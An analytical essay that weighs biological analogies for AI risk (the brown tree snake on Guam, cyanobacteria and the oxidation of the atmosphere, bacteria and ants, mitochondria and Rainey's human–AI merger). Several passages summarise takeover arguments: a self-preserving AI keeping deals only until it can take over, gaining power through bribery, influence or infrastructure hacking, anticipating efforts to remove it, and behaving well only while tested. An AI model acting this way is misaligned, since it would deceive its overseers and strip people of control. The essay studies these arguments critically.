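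People have not found a way to remove the snakes from Guam. They set traps. They have also air-dropped dead mice containing acetaminophen, a common painkiller that is poisonous to snakes (USDA APHIS, *NWRC Research Areas*). But USGS (2026) reports that when people remove snakes, the population's growth rate recovers within a year. The United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves the island, but in 2020 biologists found an established population on Cocos Island, just off Guam's southern shore.

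The snake didn't need intelligence to spread across Guam, because its prey had no defences against it, nothing hunted it and it had plenty to eat. The Mariana crow belongs to one of the cleverest families of birds, yet only five were left on the island by 1996. Guam is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that better minds take over, but a better one for the danger from something that multiplies quickly among parties that have never faced anything like it. Banks, courts and elections developed to cope with human opponents, who work at human speed and can't copy themselves, so they may be about as unprepared for hostile AI as Guam's birds were for the snake.

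### How often newcomers succeed

Guam is a biased sample of one because it is famous for how bad its invasion was. Biologists have long used a more general "tens rule", which holds that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive. By this rule, an introduced species has about a 1% chance of becoming invasive.

Later studies of vertebrates found far higher success rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005) found a rate of about 50% at each step in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*. Jeschke compared mammals with birds in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* and found that mammals succeeded much more often. The last column of the table multiplies the success rates for the two steps.

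| Class | Establish | Of those, become invasive | Invasive species from 1,000 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any species (tens rule) | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | 170 |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | About 50% | About 50% | About 250 |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | About 498 |

The forecast for a newly introduced mammal is therefore about 1% if we use the rate for all species and about 50% if we use the rate for mammals. The higher figures may be too high, because failed introductions often go unrecorded. Studies also define "invasive" differently. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whereas Roy and colleagues required evidence of harm and found it for only 14% of established alien vertebrates.

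It is not obvious which of these classes, if any, an AI would belong to. People can therefore support a low estimate by citing the tens rule or a high one by citing mammals, without having learned anything about AI.

Even a low success rate would make an eventual success likely if people kept trying. If each introduction has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.9% for 1,000. Releases of AI systems wouldn't be independent, since developers use similar methods and can learn from one another's accidents. That could make all the systems safer or give them all the same flaw.

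### Whether humans are an invasive species

Some researchers consider humans the worst invasive species. The archaeologist Curtis Marean argued this in *Scientific American* in 2015. He credited the spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa to an unusual willingness to cooperate with people outside the family, combined with weapons that could kill from a distance. In 2000, Robert Sanford and Sally Horn described people in the American tropics as an exotic, invasive species because they burned forest, planted maize and favoured trees with large, nutritious fruit. Götmark draws on both in *Is Homo sapiens an invasive species?* and adds that humans do far more damage than the species they call invasive, and cause those species to spread.

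The usual objection to calling humans an invasive species is that the term applies only to species that people have moved. Animals that reach new land by themselves are only extending their range, as most species do when they can. Biologists adopted the IPBES definition, which refers to movement "by human activities", to pick out movements that people could prevent. Its wording could be stretched to cover the people who paddled to Australia, since they moved themselves, but nobody was in a position to prevent that migration.

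Calling humans an invasive species doesn't change why they succeeded, so it adds no evidence about AI. The definition fits AI better than it fits humans, because people would have introduced the AI to the places where it did harm. People therefore have chances to stop AI that mammoths never had to stop humans.

### AI in the human niche

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the comparison through a thought experiment about a new species of humans who don't die of old age, get 30% faster at thinking and acting each year, and can instantly produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. They would be about 14 times as fast after 10 years and 190 times after 20. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this species would clearly end up with more influence over the future than ordinary humans, and conclude that AIs could "become like an invasive species". They think people's only advantage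 over AIs is moving first, and that the race to build AI is using it up.

In their account, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people without work has already expanded its influence at their expense, even if it has no idea what a human is. (They also expect competition to favour AIs that do this, which is a claim about evolvable AI.)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, first compares AI to predators, which would harm themselves by hunting their prey to extinction. The researchers think invasive species are a closer match because predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas companies design AI to do what people do.

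Invasion biology complicates this argument, because an occupied niche is supposed to be harder to enter than an empty one. An AI designed for the human niche should therefore meet more resistance, and it would have to fill that niche better than people do. Bengio and colleagues assume it would, since they are writing about superintelligence.

"Niche" also covers two different things here. An AI that does people's jobs takes their wages, but it doesn't eat their food. Whether they go hungry depends on who owns the AI and how governments share out what it produces. Competition in the ecological sense requires both parties to use up the same resources, and a standard model shows what follows:

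R = K − a × I

In the equation R = K − aI, R is the number of residents that can survive, K is the number that could survive without invaders, I is the number of invaders, and a is the fraction of one resident's needs that each invader uses up. Suppose Earth can support 10 billion people and each copy of an AI uses a thousandth of what a person needs. A trillion copies would leave room for 9 billion people, and 10 trillion would leave room for none. If the AI used only resources that people don't need, a would be zero and any number of copies could coexist with people. The equation has no term for intelligence, though intelligence could affect every term.

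### What happens to the residents

Many native species survive invasions. New Zealand has gained roughly as many wild plant species from abroad as it had natives, but has lost only a handful of the natives. Some others may still be dying out slowly, but plants that compete for light and soil seem to eliminate one another much less often than predators eliminate prey. Hendrycks, Bengio and their co-authors mostly describe competition, whereas Guam's birds died of predation, so the birds may be a poor guide to the risk they describe. Humans are also less exposed than a bird confined to one island because they live on every continent. However, people bred some of Guam's birds in captivity to save them from extinction, and nobody outside Earth could do the same for humans.

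A bigger problem for the invasive species model is that AI needs people to build and power it, while a brown tree snake needs only food and a mate. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI may depend on human labour for a while, but argue that it could still gain power by paying people, influencing leaders or breaking into critical infrastructure.

Guam shows how this kind of protection can fail. The snakes needed prey but not any particular species, so introduced animals sustained them after the birds had gone. Robots could likewise replace the people an AI depends on.

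Eradication succeeds more often than Guam might suggest. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded over the past century. Most attempts in the sea and connected waters failed because the species could keep coming back. By analogy, an AI confined to one data centre, like a rat on a small island, would be easier to remove than one that had copied itself across the internet, like a mussel in the sea. Unlike rats or mussels, however, an AI could try to predict what the people removing it would do next.

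### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Invasions are a small part of how species interact, and some writers think they give a misleading picture of AI. They believe powerful parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Mutualism benefits both parties. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. Parties avoid each other when both find it easier to keep away, as swimmers do with jellyfish. Indifference means one party hardly notices the other, which is how most people treat plankton.

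Greater ability alone is no reason to expect an AI to destroy people, even if the AI isn't kind. An AI that could easily destroy people could also easily avoid them or find ways to work with them. Even a much weaker opponent can make a war damaging for the stronger side, and a sensible AI would take that into account.

The claim that such arrangements are usual has the same weakness as the tens rule, because it depends on which species one counts. Disaster is very rare if the count includes every species of plankton that people have ignored, but common if it includes only large animals on land that people wanted. The second class seems closer to the case people worry about, since AI already uses land, water and electricity.

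A stronger objection, from Bengio and colleagues, is that bargains depend on a balance of power. Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 100. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning a fight that would use up its own resources worth 30, fighting is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to it, and it should accept any deal that gives it more than 20. If it has a 99% chance of winning and would use up resources worth only 1, fighting is worth 98. A peaceful deal is still possible, but people would keep at most 2.

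The deal might not last either. An AI that agreed to share while weak would have a reason to break the deal once strong, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to act first. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI can take over.

Avoidance and indifference weaken as protections in a similar way. Swimmers avoid jellyfish partly because there is no cheap way to get rid of them all. Being ignored is safe for plankton in the open ocean, but much less safe for a beetle in a forest that people are clearing for cattle.

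Mutualism may be more plausible between people and AI than between Guam's birds and the snakes, which could use the birds only as food. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, and that ants could otherwise do useful jobs such as cleaning inside narrow pipes. People and AI can already communicate. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that an AI thinking hundreds of times faster than people would find working with them a nuisance. That does not rule out trade, which can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, as long as the better side's time is limited. But if another copy of the AI costs less to run than a person costs to feed, the AI has no reason to pay that person enough to live on.

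## Bacteria: a planet transformed without intelligence

The brown tree snake emptied Guam's forests of birds despite having very little intelligence. Bacteria, which have none, changed the whole planet about 2.4 billion years ago by adding oxygen to its air. But writers on the far future usually mention bacteria to illustrate how far behind its successors humanity might one day be.

### How oxygen built up

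Photosynthesis uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into sugars and other organic matter. It needs a supply of electrons, and the first photosynthetic bacteria took theirs from substances such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, which were plentiful only in some places. Cyanobacteria, sometimes called blue-green algae, evolved a way to take electrons from water. This let them live in far more places, and it left oxygen as waste:

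CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter. *An early diverging SQR enzyme in Antarctic Gloeobacterales indicates sulfide tolerance* (2026), a study of primitive cyanobacteria, puts the origin of this kind of photosynthesis at about 3.3 billion years ago, some 900 million years before oxygen became a lasting part of the air.

The delay arose partly because decay reverses the reaction. When dead cells decay in air, they use up as much oxygen as they released while growing, so a surplus builds up only if mud buries some of the organic matter first. The burial of organic matter and certain minerals now leaves a surplus of about 500 million tonnes of oxygen a year, based on figures in Kasting and Ji's *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (2025). At that rate, the oxygen in today's air would take more than two million years to accumulate, even if nothing consumed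 any of it.

On the early Earth, dissolved iron in the sea reacted with oxygen and sank, forming the striped rocks known as banded iron formations. Hydrogen and other volcanic gases also consumed oxygen, as did minerals on land. Kasting and Ji think that for hundreds of millions of years oxygen was common only in "oases", such as mats of cyanobacteria and parts of the sea surface. By their estimate, oxygen that escaped from an oasis drifted downwind and lasted about four hours in the air.

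Researchers still disagree about why oxygen finally began to accumulate in the atmosphere. Volcanoes may have started releasing less of the gases that react with oxygen, or cyanobacteria may have become more productive.

### Evidence for the rise of oxygen

The best evidence for this change, the Great Oxidation Event, comes from sulphur. Sulphur atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. When ultraviolet light breaks up volcanic sulphur dioxide in air without oxygen, it produces several sulphur compounds with unusual proportions of these isotopes. The compounds reach the sea floor separately, so the unusual proportions survive in the rock. Oxygen turns nearly all the sulphur into a single compound, sulphate, and the differences average out. A hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen would be enough. The unusual proportions are common in rocks older than about 2.4 billion years and almost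 absent from rocks younger than 2.3 billion years.

Sulphur from weathering old rocks could also have carried the signal into younger rocks and made the change look later than it was. Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, found that this effect was barely detectable worldwide. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (2021) lists several independent signs of the same change, including the first rust-coloured rocks on land and the disappearance from river sandstones of mineral grains that oxygen destroys.

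The evidence for oxygen before the event is weaker. Traces of chromium and molybdenum suggest that cyanobacteria were producing oxygen by 3 billion years ago, but other early signs have not held up. Australian rocks had seemed to record a "whiff" of oxygen shortly before the main rise, but Cosmos reports that a new analysis found that fluids had probably carried those signs into the rocks hundreds of millions of years after they formed.

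The rise wasn't sudden. *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* (Heard, Ostrander and colleagues, 2025) dates it to between 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago and reports that oxygen may have risen and fallen several times in that period. A model in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event* (Wogan, Catling and colleagues, 2022) shows that large swings were possible. Heard and colleagues also measured vanadium isotopes in South African shales, because the isotopes settle in different proportions where the water contains oxygen. They concluded that soon after 2.32 billion years ago, shallow seas in many places held at least about 4% of the oxygen that surface water holds now.

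Nobody knows how much oxygen the air contained afterwards. Kasting and Ji argue for about 10% of today's level, but other estimates for the following billion years or so go as low as 0.01%.

### Whether oxygen caused a mass extinction

In many popular accounts, oxygen poisoned most life at the time. Grist describes a mass extinction that killed "countless species of bacteria", and Discover makes the same claim in *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*. The claim also appears in scholarly journals. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* (2022) calls the extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events that our planet has ever known".

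The Great Oxidation Event may have been a mass extinction, but nobody has the evidence to show it. Palaeontologists recognise later mass extinctions because many kinds of shell and bone disappear from the rocks at about the same time, but bacteria leave very few fossils. According to *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025), the oldest fossils identified as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old, so even the organisms that caused the change left no known fossils from the time. Chemical traces can show that oxygen was present, but not how many species lived before and after it appeared.

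The claim is mainly an inference from the fact that oxygen poisons many microbes that live without it and disables the enzyme that cyanobacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. Many microbes near the surface probably died, but most of the deep sea stayed free of oxygen long after the event, leaving plenty of room for microbes that couldn't tolerate it. Many of their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts. According to *The evolution and spread of sulfur cycling enzymes reflect the redox state* (2023), microbes that use sulphate instead of oxygen still carry out up to half of the breakdown of organic matter in the seabed.

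There is some direct evidence of a die-off, but it dates from a few hundred million years after oxygen first rose. ZME Science (2019) describes a study of barite from islands in Canada's Hudson Bay. Barite can preserve a chemical record of the air, and the researchers inferred from it that the total amount of life collapsed about 2 billion years ago. The suggested cause was too little oxygen rather than too much. ScienceAlert reports that a later study of Russian rocks casts doubt on this explanation.

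Oxygen may also have cooled the planet. It removes methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and Kasting and Ji estimate that methane had kept the early Earth 6 to 12°C warmer. Ice sheets may have covered most or all of the planet around the time oxygen rose. However, in some models, there was far too little methane for its loss to have mattered.

The benefits to later life are much clearer. High in the atmosphere, oxygen forms ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Cells that use oxygen can also get about 15 times as much energy from the same sugar as cells that ferment it, and nearly all animals depend on this extra energy.

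### Changing a planet without controlling it

Cyanobacteria altered Earth more deeply than people have, though they took hundreds of millions of years rather than a few centuries. Changing the planet is therefore not enough to show that intelligence confers control. A changed planet is roughly what we would expect from any organism that spreads widely and produces a lot of waste, whether or not it can think.

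Cyanobacteria did not control the change they caused. Grist notes that they couldn't have stopped even if they had known what they were doing. If the loss of methane froze the seas, many cyanobacteria froze too. People, by contrast, can sometimes choose the outcome. For example, they guarded some gorillas and not others, and the guarded ones multiplied. The second species argument should rest on decisions like these rather than on the size of humanity's effects.

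The event also suggests that AI might not leave people alone just because it used different resources. Cyanobacteria lived on water and sunlight, and many of the microbes around them didn't need sunlight, but the oxygen that cyanobacteria gave off as waste could still poison them. In the equation for competing species, R = K − aI, the microbes' a, the strength of competition, could have been close to zero while the oxygen reduced K, the number that could survive even without competition. A machine economy that ran on resources people had no use for could harm them in the same way, for instance through heat or pollution. It could do this without being intelligent, though an intelligent one would be harder to stop.

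### What it would mean to be like bacteria

The idea that people might be to their successors as bacteria are to people has no clear single author. The cosmologist Martin Rees, in *Deep Time And The Far Future*, writes that evolution after humans, "organic or inorganic", could bring greater changes than the ones from single-celled organisms to us. He points out that the sun has about six billion years left, and that genetic modification and machine intelligence will make change much faster than natural selection did. This shows that there is time for an enormous change, but not that AI will bring one soon or that anyone will lose control when it comes.

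Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison about aliens, who he feared might not see us "as any more valuable than we see bacteria", The Conversation reported in 2016. Writing about thinking machines in *Close to the Singularity* (1995), the computer scientist Danny Hillis called people "the amoebas", unable to work out what they were creating.

These writers are describing several different relations, which needn't go together.

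| Relation | Humans and bacteria | A future AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | People can plan and invent, and bacteria can't | The AI might be far better at things people can already do |
| Comprehension | Bacteria understand nothing about people | People might understand some of what the AI does |
| Power | People can kill bacteria in a wound but can't rid the planet of them | The AI might be able to kill everyone |
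| Descent | People descend partly from ancient bacteria | People build the AI and train it on their writing |
| Dependence | People would die without bacteria | The AI needs people until machines can do their work |

Hillis was mostly concerned with comprehension. He had been evolving computer programs that put words in alphabetical order. He started with random instructions, kept the 10% of programs that did best, combined parts of them and repeated this for many generations. The final program sorted perfectly, but he couldn't explain how it worked. He could still test it and could have deleted it, so losing the ability to understand a machine is different from losing control of it. The danger is greater with a machine that can recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends.

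Bacteria are a poor example of limited understanding because they don't understand anything. In a 2005 interview, *Expectations For A Final Theory?*, Rees used chimpanzees instead. Chimpanzees can't grasp every level of reality, so he thought it would be surprising if people could. This is a better comparison, but people can also ask for explanations, which chimpanzees can't. How much that would help depends on whether the AI answered honestly.

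The idea that AI would be our descendant doesn't offer much comfort either. In a 1998 essay on the Long Now Foundation's website, Hillis suggests that we may understand our successors no better than a caterpillar understands becoming a butterfly. Unlike the caterpillar, though, someone who helps to build an AI, or whose writing helps to train it, does not become the successor.

### How bacteria have fared

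If people did end up like bacteria, they might have little to fear. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria contain about 70 gigatons of carbon and humans 0.06, or nearly 1,200 to one. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but even at the low end they would outweigh people at least a hundredfold. About 90% of bacteria by weight live deep underground, where some take thousands of years to replace themselves. Without those, the bacteria on land and in the sea still outweigh people by about 150 to one.

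Bacteria don't move much, though. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the world's bacteria and similar microbes together move far less than 50 gigatonne-kilometres a year under their own power, compared with 4,000 for people. Still, bacteria live in boiling springs and kilometres down in rock, and people have never eradicated a bacterial disease. Between 1952 and 1964, the World Health Organization and UNICEF treated about 50 million people for yaws, a bacterial infection of the skin and bones. Cases fell by about 95%, then rose again once the campaign wound down.

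People also need bacteria much more than bacteria need people. *Bacteria Are the Cake*, a book extract by the Harvard palaeontologist Knoll, argues that plants and animals evolved to fit into a bacterial world. Every protein contains nitrogen, and before fertiliser factories, microbes supplied nearly all the nitrogen that plants could use. Bacteria in the gut help people digest food, and bacteria that became parts of larger cells let those cells use oxygen. The article in The Conversation objects that Hawking flattered us, since people would be much less valuable to aliens than bacteria are to people.

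More complex life did not replace bacteria, which carried on, mostly doing things that nothing else could do. This is some evidence that a more capable newcomer need not remove what came before it, but it is weak evidence about AI, because companies are designing AI to do the work that people do. People have already taken over part of one bacterial job by making fertiliser, and an AI might replace its human helpers one job at a time.

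Bacteria also survive for reasons that don't apply to people. They are tiny, so they need very little, and there are roughly 10³⁰ of them. A disaster that killed all but one in 100,000 of each would leave about 10²⁵ bacteria and about 80,000 people. Under ideal conditions, some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so a single cell could have 8 billion descendants in 11 hours. A population of 1,000 people growing by 3% a year, which is fast for humans, would need more than 500 years to reach 8 billion.

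The survival of a whole group is also a very low standard. Nobody minds when soap kills a million bacteria, because others replace them and, as far as anyone knows, bacteria don't suffer. If only 80,000 people were left alive, humanity would have survived as a species, but the deaths of everyone else would still be the worst disaster in history.

### Humans as ants

In 1999 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis warned that machines vastly more intelligent than people might care no more about us than we do about ants. In one respect, ants fit the worry about AI better than bacteria do, because ants are often in our way. Builders pour concrete over their nests, and people poison the ones that get into kitchens, usually without hating them.

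Ants have done well under human dominance. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for every person. Like bacteria, they are small and numerous, and most live where nobody has a reason to kill them. The success of ants as a group doesn't help those that die when people pave over their nests. People are large and need farms, water and cities, so they would be in the way of a machine seeking land much more often than ants are in the way of people.

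The two images also make the gap in ability look bigger than the argument needs. Gorillas are far closer to people in ability than ants are, but have fared far worse under human dominance.

### Whether there is a ladder to be higher on

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, thinks comparisons like these depend on a mistake about evolution. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that people imagine a ladder with bacteria at the bottom, humans near the top and AI on the next rung. But all living species come from the same three billion years or more of successful reproduction. Bacteria alive today are as evolved as people, but are adapted to different conditions, such as boiling springs.

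Kelly says the same of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do, and nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that AIs will be different from us rather than above us.

He is right about evolution, and his point counts against the view that AI must replace humans because it is the next stage. It is a weaker objection to the second species argument. Gorillas are stronger than people and better at living in a forest, and a squirrel may have a better memory for acorns, but people still decide what happens to the forest. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* uses "intelligence" to mean something closer to how well an agent pursues its goals. In that sense, an AI needs only an overall advantage in the abilities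 that matter for control, even if people remain better at some things.

People who make this reply still have to say what those abilities are. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that discussions of superintelligence usually skip this step. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2015 statement of the second species argument, which used gorillas as its example, and objects that gorillas give listeners a picture of helplessness but don't show how a machine's abilities would give it power over people who resist it. Likely candidates for those abilities include hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. Each needs its own evidence, and an AI could be very good at some and poor at others.

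Kelly also expected engineering trade-offs to prevent one system from doing everything well, much as a Swiss army knife is worse at each job than a dedicated tool. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2017, because a single general-purpose model such as Claude can now work on advanced mathematics, write software and answer everyday questions. Trade-offs may still exist, but they haven't kept general systems below the level of human specialists.

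Last, he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Intelligence probably does have limits, but it would be a strange coincidence if a brain that runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal had reached them. Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one almost as soon as they could. The long wait before farming makes it doubtful that they started so quickly, but even a slow start is no reason to think humans are at the maximum.

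## Mitochondria: merger instead of replacement

Most bacteria carried on much as before when more complex life evolved, but one kind stopped living on its own. Its descendants are mitochondria, the parts of our cells that use oxygen to get energy from food. The bacterium merged with the cell it moved into, rather than replacing it or dying out. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg treat this merger as a precedent for what might happen to humans and AI.

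### How a bacterium became part of a cell

The host was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but is only distantly related to one. The newcomer was an alphaproteobacterium, a member of a large group of bacteria, many of which still live freely. In *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) put the merger at about 2 billion years ago. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) estimate that it was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, around the time oxygen built up in the air. They based this estimate on differences between related genes, using fossils to calibrate how fast the differences accumulate.

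Nobody knows how the bacterium got inside its host. The host may have swallowed it as food and failed to digest it. Or the two may have lived side by side, each using what the other gave off, until the host surrounded the bacterium. In one version of this idea, the host, an archaeon, lived on hydrogen that the bacterium released as waste. Kay and colleagues couldn't tell whether the host was able to swallow other cells before the bacterium arrived.

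Once inside, the bacterium got its food from the host, and in time it supplied the host with ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. When one of the bacteria in a cell broke open, some of its DNA could end up in the host's chromosomes. The host could then make a bacterial protein itself, but this helped the remaining bacteria only if the protein could get inside them. Bacteria have systems for pushing proteins out but generally none for taking them in, which is why *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) treats this step as a main hurdle. Most proteins bound for a mitochondrion now start with a short sequence that directs them there.

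Once the host could deliver a protein to the bacterium, the bacterium no longer needed its own gene for it, so a mutation that destroyed the gene did no harm. Each loss left the bacterium less able to live outside the host. Mitochondria still divide, but only inside a cell and with proteins the host makes. The table compares them with free-living relatives, whose gene counts come from *The genetics of aerotolerant growth in an alphaproteobacterium*.

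| | How it lives | Genes for proteins |
|---|---|---|
| *Sphingomonas wittichii* | Free-living | About 5,300 |
| *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* | Free-living | About 4,200 |
| *Zymomonas mobilis* | Free-living, with an unusually small genome | 1,915 |
| The most gene-rich mitochondria | Inside certain single-celled organisms | 66 |
| Human mitochondria | Inside human cells | 13 |
| Yeast mitochondria | Inside yeast cells | 8 |

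The most gene-rich mitochondria have only about 3% as many genes as *Zymomonas*, and human mitochondria have less than 1%. None of these bacteria is the ancestor of mitochondria, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many genes mitochondria have lost. A human mitochondrion contains more than 1,100 kinds of protein, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for about 99% of them.

Many of those proteins never belonged to the original bacterium. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the mitochondrion of the last common ancestor of all animals, plants, fungi and other complex life. Of the proteins that came from bacteria or archaea, they could trace only about 15% to alphaproteobacteria. Some of the rest may also have come from alphaproteobacteria but changed too much to recognise. Even so, the host seems to have rebuilt much of the mitochondrion with proteins from other sources.

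A similar merger is at an earlier stage in *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium roughly 90 to 140 million years ago. Sørensen and colleagues report that the bacterium's descendants have lost about two thirds of their genes and import hundreds of proteins from the host. Each amoeba has two of these descendants and passes one to the new cell when it divides.

### When two individuals become one

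In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed the theory of major evolutionary transitions, meaning changes in how organisms store and pass on hereditary information. Their list of eight included the origin of complex cells and the origin of human language. They noticed that after such a transition, things that used to reproduce alone could often reproduce only as parts of something larger. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts the main criticism of the list, that its items don't all belong together. Language, for instance, changed human societies enormously, but people still reproduce as individuals.

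Many biologists now prefer a narrower idea, the transition in individuality, in which former individuals become parts of a new one and natural selection acts mainly on the whole. Selection can act on the wholes only if they differ from one another, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents.

Partners can depend on each other completely without meeting these conditions. Fig trees need fig wasps to pollinate them, and the wasps can breed only in figs. But a fig seed doesn't contain a wasp, so each new tree has to attract its own, and selection continues to shape them as two species. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues more generally that when partners are unrelated, a transition requires some way for offspring to inherit them together.

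Even after some 2 billion years together, mitochondria and their hosts still have some conflicting interests. In most plants, mitochondria reach the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. Some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds. This helps the mitochondria but harms the plant's other genes, and many plants have evolved genes in the nucleus that restore pollen production.

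### From inherited phones to a new individual

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people could set off such a transition with a simple rule. Everyone would have to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and parents would have to copy its contents to a device for each child. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would inherit both. If some combinations led to more surviving children, selection would act on person and device together. At first only the device would depend fully on its owner, but Rainey expects selection to make people dependent on their devices too. He suggests copying from one parent only, since mitochondria inherited from both parents would probably compete in ways that harmed the child. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what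 children inherit.

Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the mixtures and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures with the most even balance, both strains survived. So a rule imposed from outside can keep two partners together. The experiment didn't show the strains becoming dependent on each other, and Rainey relies on computer models for that step.

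Rainey and Hochberg described a different arrangement in an opinion article in *PNAS* in September 2025. In the opening, which Bownds (2025) quotes in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine a single AI system spread through society that doesn't reproduce but learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do. People would supply energy and reproduction, while the AI coordinated them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists see as early signs, such as AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get.

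Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sorts the possibilities into three routes:

1. One or more lasting AI systems change which people thrive, without reproducing.
2. AI systems copy themselves and evolve, then form partnerships with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. (Some researchers think evolvable AI could be a major transition even without human partners.)
3. Parents pass AI to their children, as in the 2023 proposal.

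Rainey now says that the first route would not by itself produce a full evolutionary individual, because nothing made of humans and AI together would have offspring. That is a large concession, since the first route is the arrangement in the *PNAS* article. A society with its own AI might outcompete another, but Rainey had already compared this in 2023 to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, where one population spreads and another shrinks but no new kind of individual appears.

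### Whether people and AI could meet the conditions

The third route has trouble with inheritance. A standard equation shows why:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a population's average from one generation to the next. S is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for the whole population. The number h² measures how closely children resemble their parents, from 0 (no more than they resemble anyone else) to 1 (exactly, on average).

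Suppose we score each family's AI on how much it helps them raise children. The average is 50, and families with better AI have slightly more children, so S is 2. If parents copy their AI faithfully, h² is 1 and the next generation's average is 52. If a company gives every child the same new model instead, h² is 0 and selection between families has no effect on the next generation's average, even if the new model scores 80. The current situation is much closer to the second case, since a few companies supply the same models to nearly all their customers and replace them every few months or years. Parents could hand down saved conversations and settings, but most of what the AI can do would still come from the company.

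It would also be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take about 1,000 years. Almost no government has lasted long enough to enforce the inheritance rule for that long.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that businesses might make this transition faster. A company could put its routines and accumulated knowledge into an AI, copy the AI to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one, and competition would favour businesses that copied themselves well. Rainey expects businesses to select and keep workers who follow the AI's instructions.

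This avoids the wait for human generations, but the new business would inherit the AI but not the people. It would recruit them, much as young Hawaiian bobtail squid collect glowing bacteria from the sea after they hatch. The workers' children wouldn't belong to the company. Businesses of this kind could evolve, and could be unpleasant to work for, without humans becoming parts of a new individual. Schönfeldt, whose ideas about businesses Rainey acknowledges, writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and self-copying AI could enter such a process.

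Rainey has become more cautious. In 2023 he called a human–AI transition "imminently realizable". The 2026 paper calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the paper "does not predict that this will happen". The later position is more reasonable, because people can describe the conditions for a merger quite precisely, but those conditions are not currently met.

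### A partner that people made

The bacterium that became mitochondria could feed itself and reproduce before it met its host. Natural selection had shaped its genes for its own survival, so its interests were at first separate from the host's and the two had to be aligned. AI has no such history, because people copy it. A merger with AI would therefore have to begin by giving it a way to be inherited, which the bacterium already had.

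Rainey calls this kind of transition "autogenic", meaning that one partner arises from within the other's lineage. He warns that people may not notice it because they will still think of the AI as a tool. He also points out that something made from within can become a separate party. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have evolved to spread from one animal to another. Each began as an animal's own cells and is now a separate lineage, and the one in dogs has outlived its first host by thousands of years.

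Rainey thinks people would not be protected after a merger with AI just because they had made it. Selection acting on the merged whole would favour whichever part coordinated it best, and people could end up like mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". Rainey is right that selection would not depend on who made the AI. But people, unlike the archaeon that merged with the ancestor of mitochondria, could refuse to make AI inheritable in the first place.

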